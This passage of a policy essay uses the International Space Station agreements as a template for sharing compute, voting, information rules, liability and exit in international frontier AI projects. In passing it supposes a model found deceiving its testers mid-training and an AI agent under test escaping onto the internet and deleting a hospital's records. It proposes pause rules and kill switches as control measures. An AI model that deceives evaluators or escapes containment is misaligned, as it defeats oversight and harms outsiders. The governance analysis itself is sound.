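The bill is fair in one sense, because every member pays about $3,333 for each chip it can power. But Europe could run fewer than half of the chips it had a right to use, and would have to barter with the United States for electricity to run the rest. Such a mismatch is workable on the station because some experiments need room but little power, whereas a chip in a training run draws close to its full power for weeks. An AI agreement should therefore replace the two sets of percentages with one, and divide hours on chips that already have power and a network connection.

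Ageing causes a larger problem. A permanent 51 per cent share of a station module has lasting value because the module can remain useful for decades, but AI chips fall behind within a few years. If a member later added 10,000 chips, each three times as fast as Japan's 10,000, Japan's chips would provide only a quarter of the combined capacity. Under Article 14 of the Agreement, adding capability to the station leaves existing rights unchanged and gives nobody an automatic share in the new hardware. If the campus followed the same rule, Japan would keep its majority of the old chips but have no claim on the fast ones. The members could avoid this by recalculating shares each year from the computing capacity each has in service.

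Private companies own most of the compute used for frontier AI, so a government that wanted to contribute some would usually have to rent it. Renting takes cash, which the station's rules were designed to avoid. A joint AI agreement could instead let companies contribute compute directly in return for time on the shared system or some other benefit.

Model weights fit the formula worst. The Partners can divide crew time because Europe cannot use an hour that Japan has used. But a member could not run a model with 46.7 per cent of its weights, and a member with a full copy could ignore any later cut in its share. Whoever owns the model, the members should keep the weights in one place and divide the computing time available for running it. That time is scarce, and the project can withhold it from a member that does not pay.

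### How governments pool computing and research money now

European countries already share some supercomputers according to what each contributes. EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers. Under the regulation published by the European Union (2021), the undertaking owns each machine either alone or together with participating states. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* describes the role of a "hosting consortium", a group of states or private partners that agree to help pay for buying and running a particular machine. For LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the Joint Undertaking gets half of the computing time, and the consortium's member countries divide the other half according to what each has paid.

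This method is simpler than the station's because the contributions are mostly money, which the members can add up. It also handles ageing machines and new members better. Each machine has its own group of owners and its own shares, which lapse when the machine is retired, and a country that missed one purchase can join the next. A frontier AI project could do the same for each generation of chips. The drawback is that members must send cash to a common buyer and accept that the contract may go to another country's firms.

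EuroHPC's founding rules lacked an adequate legal basis for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites in which public bodies would invest alongside companies. The Commission proposed an amendment to provide one. The current version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) dates from 20 January 2026.

In AI safety research, the nearest equivalent is the Alignment Project, the UK-led fund that Canada joined. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 won grants. The funders now include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and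 Amazon Web Services) and several philanthropic organisations, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project can also offer cloud computing and credits for using AI models.

The fund gives its money to outside researchers whom expert reviewers select. It does not need a table of percentages, because funders do not receive a quota of the work in proportion to their payments. This arrangement is sensible for research that everyone can use once it is published. It also makes joining easy, because a new funder takes nothing from the others.

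The bargain does not cover access to the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot order a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. Companies may be willing to give more for a specific purpose. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the Alignment Project's total. A joint safety programme could ask for something closer to Article 9, in which a company commits by contract to a fixed amount of model access each year in return for test results or security work it would otherwise have to pay for.

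The Alignment Project is also vulnerable to the problem that damaged the station in 2002. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), published in February, promised a second round of grants, which the institute expected to open that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Copying Article 15 would not prevent such a gap, because that article excuses a government whose legislature has not approved the money. A safety programme that hires researchers for several years needs funding commitments of the same length, like those Europe and Canada made for their parts of the station.

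## Making decisions, protecting information and leaving

Members of a joint project will sometimes disagree about how to run it, even after they have fixed their shares. Under Article 7 of the Agreement, the bodies that manage the station aim for consensus, and the memoranda are to provide for cases where the Partners cannot reach it.

### Who decides when the Partners disagree

The Multilateral Coordination Board is the top body for running the station. Each of the five agencies has a seat on it, and NASA chairs it. Under the memorandum between NASA and ESA, the chair may decide alone if the board cannot reach consensus in the time available.

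An agency that objects to a decision can ask for consultations, which begin between officials and can go up to the heads of the agencies and then to governments. Until the consultations end, the agency may delay carrying out the decision on its own elements. The board cannot take away a right that a memorandum grants, such as Europe's share of its laboratory.

The chair cannot decide issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic in nature", including political ones, which go only to consultation. The memorandum names nobody to decide whether an issue is political, so a Partner that is losing a technical argument has a reason to call the issue political.

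The 2001 dispute over the station's first paying visitor was partly technical and partly political. Russia had sold a Soyuz seat to Dennis Tito, an American investor. NASA objected that Tito had not trained enough and would arrive during a demanding stage of assembly. In March NASA turned him away from training in Houston, and the two Russian cosmonauts on the flight at first refused to train without him. The Partners granted an exemption on 24 April, four days before launch. Tito had to accept responsibility for any damage and could enter the American modules only with an escort.

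NASA's chairmanship gave it little power over Tito's flight, because the panel that approves crews works by consensus and Russia controlled the capsule and the module where he would stay. NASA could keep Tito out of its own modules but could not stop the launch. Members of an AI project should expect that whoever runs the data centre can likewise ignore the chair for as long as it is willing to accept the dispute that follows.

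### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, instead gave members votes in proportion to their use of the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The negotiators estimated use from telephone traffic, and counting long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, helped give the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could dilute that share, but not below 50.5 per cent.

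Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The United States had obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped American votes at 40 per cent.

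Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this for a project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The paper, which is a work in progress, proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the rest.

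Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that bought shares would get none. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, so the United States would need all eight other founders or some support from later members.

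This gives America's partners more influence over the largest decisions than the station's chair rule does, but less over everyday ones, because they would lose the right to delay them. A project among middle-sized powers would have no member with 52 per cent, and could borrow Intelsat's falling threshold to break a deadlock.

### Stopping a dangerous training run

Suppose that halfway through a training run, engineers find signs that the model is deceiving its testers, and some members want to stop.

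Under the station's ordinary rules, the chair could order a training run to stop if the board failed to agree. But the member whose data centre was doing the training could delay complying during consultations and keep the run going. This right to delay works well against a decision to start something, but when the decision is to stop, it protects the member that wants to continue. A run would be easier to stop if it needed several members' data centres at once, because any of those members could then refuse to continue.

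Forethought's voting rules do not list halting a run as a major decision, so the United States could stop a run or keep it going against everyone else's wishes. The proposal also includes kill switches in the data centres to guard against an American takeover of the project. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to them, but the proposal leaves open whether one leader could use them alone.

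The station's emergency rule is a better starting point. If there is no time to consult or reach consensus, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew, following procedures the Partners agreed in advance. Members of a frontier project could agree on a list of test results and incidents that require a pause, and let any founding member order a pause of, say, two weeks. Resuming early would take a two-thirds vote. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a pause would leave expensive chips idle but lose little finished work. A member might abuse this power to delay a rival, so the agreement could limit how often each member used it without another member's support.

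The members could also require consent before a run begins. Under Article 14, a Partner that wants to add a capability to the station must notify the others and get the agreement of the United States and of any Partner whose hardware or transport it would affect. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to any run larger than the last.

A joint safety programme would rarely need a casting vote, since institutes that disagree can run different experiments. It would still need the power to stop an experiment on an AI agent with access to the internet.

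### Military use

Article 1 reserves the station for "peaceful purposes" but does not define the term. Governments and lawyers have long disagreed about whether, in space law, it excludes all military activity or only aggression.

Article 9 lets each Partner judge whether a proposed use of its own element is peaceful, so the Partners need not agree. The United States can accept a military experiment in an American module even if Japan has refused the same experiment in its own laboratory. No Partner may use this power to deny another its share of the common resources, so Canada could not withhold the robot arm over an American experiment it disapproved of.

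The delegations also exchanged side letters on the point. The United States recorded its position that it could use its own elements, and its share of resources such as power, for national security purposes as it defined them. Each other Partner would decide whether to allow such work in the elements it had provided. This allowed all the Partners to sign without accepting one another's definitions.

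The ambiguity caused few problems in orbit. The Pentagon had reviewed its needs in the 1980s and found no requirement for a crewed station. Armed forces do want AI, and a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to attackers. Letting the provider judge whether a use is peaceful would still work for separate data centres, where each provider could refuse military jobs, but not for a jointly trained model, which has no single provider. A member could use the model to prepare a cyberattack from its own data centre and call the work peaceful, and the members that had supplied the data and engineers would have no say.

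A frontier agreement should therefore list the uses it forbids, require a supermajority for other military work, and let members inspect records of how each of them uses the model. Some governments might refuse to sign it, but it is better to find that out before they have paid for the model. A safety programme could use the station's wording for most of its research, but not for tests of whether a model can help build weapons or break into networks, because the results could help an attacker.

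### Sharing information

Article 19 requires the Partners to transfer the technical data and goods that both sides to a transfer consider necessary for their work on the station. Information about how the parts connect and how to operate them safely is normally shared without restriction. To attach their laboratory, European engineers needed to know the dimensions of the American port and the voltage of the power supply, but not how to manufacture the port.

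An agency may mark more sensitive material as export-controlled, commercially confidential or classified. The recipient may use it only as the notice allows, and must hold its contractors to the same terms. Agencies transfer classified material only if both sides agree. These duties continue after a Partner leaves. No Partner has to make a transfer that would break its own laws.

For an AI model, the equivalent of the port is the format in which a program sends it questions and receives answers, and members could share that freely. The weights and training methods are the equivalent of the manufacturing instructions, and many engineers in a joint frontier project would need them to do their jobs. Marking them would give little protection. Someone who steals the drawings of a rocket engine still has to build it, whereas stolen weights will run on any suitable chips. Training methods are even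 harder to contain, because engineers remember them when they go home.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect stored copies. But chips generally have to work on decrypted weights, so the project would also need physical guards, isolated networks and checks on staff wherever the model was running.

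The memorandum has a more useful rule for a safety programme. Users of the station may keep their data confidential as it passes through the communications system, but they must release any data needed to operate the station safely, and the recipients may use it only for safety. Under the same rule, a company could keep its model weights secret but would have to tell the other members about dangerous test results and incidents.

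The exception for national law would cause the most trouble. US export controls, for example, require licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Under a clause like Article 19, a joint project's promise to send such chips to a Chinese company would not oblige the US government to grant a licence, even if the members had signed the agreement before the rule existed. A project that included Chinese companies would need the licences in place before anyone paid for the chips, and a right to compensation if a later rule cut off a member's access. A safety programme could avoid most of the problem by exchanging test methods and findings while each country used its own computers.

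### Damage and liability

Under the cross-waiver in Article 16, the Partners promise not to sue one another, or one another's contractors, users and employees, for damage arising from the joint work. If a Japanese cargo craft hit the European laboratory, Europe would pay for its own repairs. Each Partner must obtain the same promise from its contractors and users. The waiver does not cover intellectual property claims, wilful misconduct, claims between a Partner and its own contractors, or claims by injured people and the families of those who die. It also cannot bind outsiders. If debris from the station damaged a house in Australia, the UN's 1972 liability convention would still apply, and the Partners would consult on how to divide the bill. An AI project could easily harm outsiders too. If an AI agent that the members were testing got onto the internet and deleted a hospital's records,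 a cross-waiver would stop the members from suing one another, but the hospital would have to work out which member to sue, with no treaty like the 1972 convention to help it. The members should name one body that outsiders can claim against, give it insurance or a common fund, and agree beforehand how to share the cost.

### Leaving the partnership

A Partner may withdraw from the Agreement on one year's written notice, during which the other Partners try to agree with it on the terms of its withdrawal. The Agreement has no clause for expelling a Partner. If consultations fail to settle a dispute, the Partners concerned can take it to conciliation, mediation or arbitration only if they all agree to do so.

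Article 28 places an extra duty on Canada, because the United States needed the Canadian robot arm to assemble the station. If Canada left, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using the arm, and would have to supply any hardware, drawings, software, spares and tools the Americans requested. The two countries would negotiate a withdrawal agreement, with adequate compensation for any elements Canada transferred. Russia accepted no such duty, although the station came to depend on Russian engines to stay in orbit.

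Canada's clause would suit an AI project in which one member hosts a data centre or maintains essential software. The departing member would keep the site running while the others moved their work, and would hand over the documentation in return for payment. The clause depends on the host's cooperation, so the project should also store working copies of its software and records in another country.

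### How the station survived the invasion of Ukraine

In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. Russia did not follow this with formal notice of withdrawal. Earlier that July, NASA and Roscosmos had agreed to fly each other's crew members. By April 2023, Russia had committed to the station until 2028, and the other four Partners had committed until 2030.

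Russia has since agreed with the United States to operate the station through 2030. Its space chief, Dmitry Bakanov, announced the extension in July 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Canada is also planning for the station's retirement in 2030 and is studying where its research could go next, according to *What happens to Canadian science in orbit after the International Space Station* (Bamford and Boucher, 2026).

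The date may move again. Kommersant's *Работу МКС могут продлить до 2032 года* (2026) reported in October that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners. SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026) reported that a US Senate committee had approved a bill in March that would keep the station operating until the same year.

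Cooperation has continued alongside new hostility. On 18 September 2026 the American president signed the Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law* (2026). Less than six weeks later, Bakanov announced that the seat exchange would run until 2030, at the Americans' request, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* reported. The recent strain between the agencies has come from an air leak in a Russian module, which engineers have been trying to stop since 2019. Kommersant reports that they may close off the leaking chamber.

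The Agreement's legal design helped keep the partnership together. It has no procedure for expulsion, so the other governments never had to vote on whether Russia could stay, and the engineers could carry on under existing arrangements. But Russia could have left on a year's notice, so the law alone does not explain why it stayed.

Physical interdependence explains more about why Russia and its partners have kept working together on the station. The Russian section draws some of its power from American solar panels, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. ESA's decisions support this explanation. In March 2022 it suspended ExoMars, a joint mission with Russia whose rover was still on the ground, but it kept working with Russia on the station. The comparison is imperfect, because ExoMars had no treaty like the Agreement behind it. Russia also had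 nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, and it does not plan to launch the first module of its own new station until 2028.

### When a departing member can keep the model

If Russia left the station, it would keep some ageing modules that were built to work with the rest, whereas a member that left a frontier AI project with a copy of the model's weights would keep what all the members had paid to develop. A one-year notice period would give it time to make the copy. The other members could not verify a promise to delete the weights, because they fit on a few storage drives. The Agreement's secrecy duties continue after a member leaves, but similar duties in an AI project would restrain only a government that still cared about its reputation or feared retaliation.

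The members would have to depend on one another for things that nobody can copy, such as chips, electricity and the staff to build the next model. A copied model loses value as better ones appear, so a member that wants the next one has a reason to stay. That reason disappears if the current model can do most of the work of building its successor, which is also when losing the weights would be most dangerous.

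That is a further reason to keep the weights in one place instead of giving each member a copy. A member's staff should lose access to the weights on the day it gives notice, though the member could keep using the model through the shared servers until its year's notice ends. The other members would also need the power, which the station's Partners lack, to suspend by a two-thirds vote any member caught copying the weights.

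A safety programme could adopt the station's exit rules almost unchanged. A departing member would keep its own institute and any findings the programme had already published. The remaining members might lose access to models from companies in that country, so the programme should sign its own contracts with those companies instead of relying on the member's government to arrange access.
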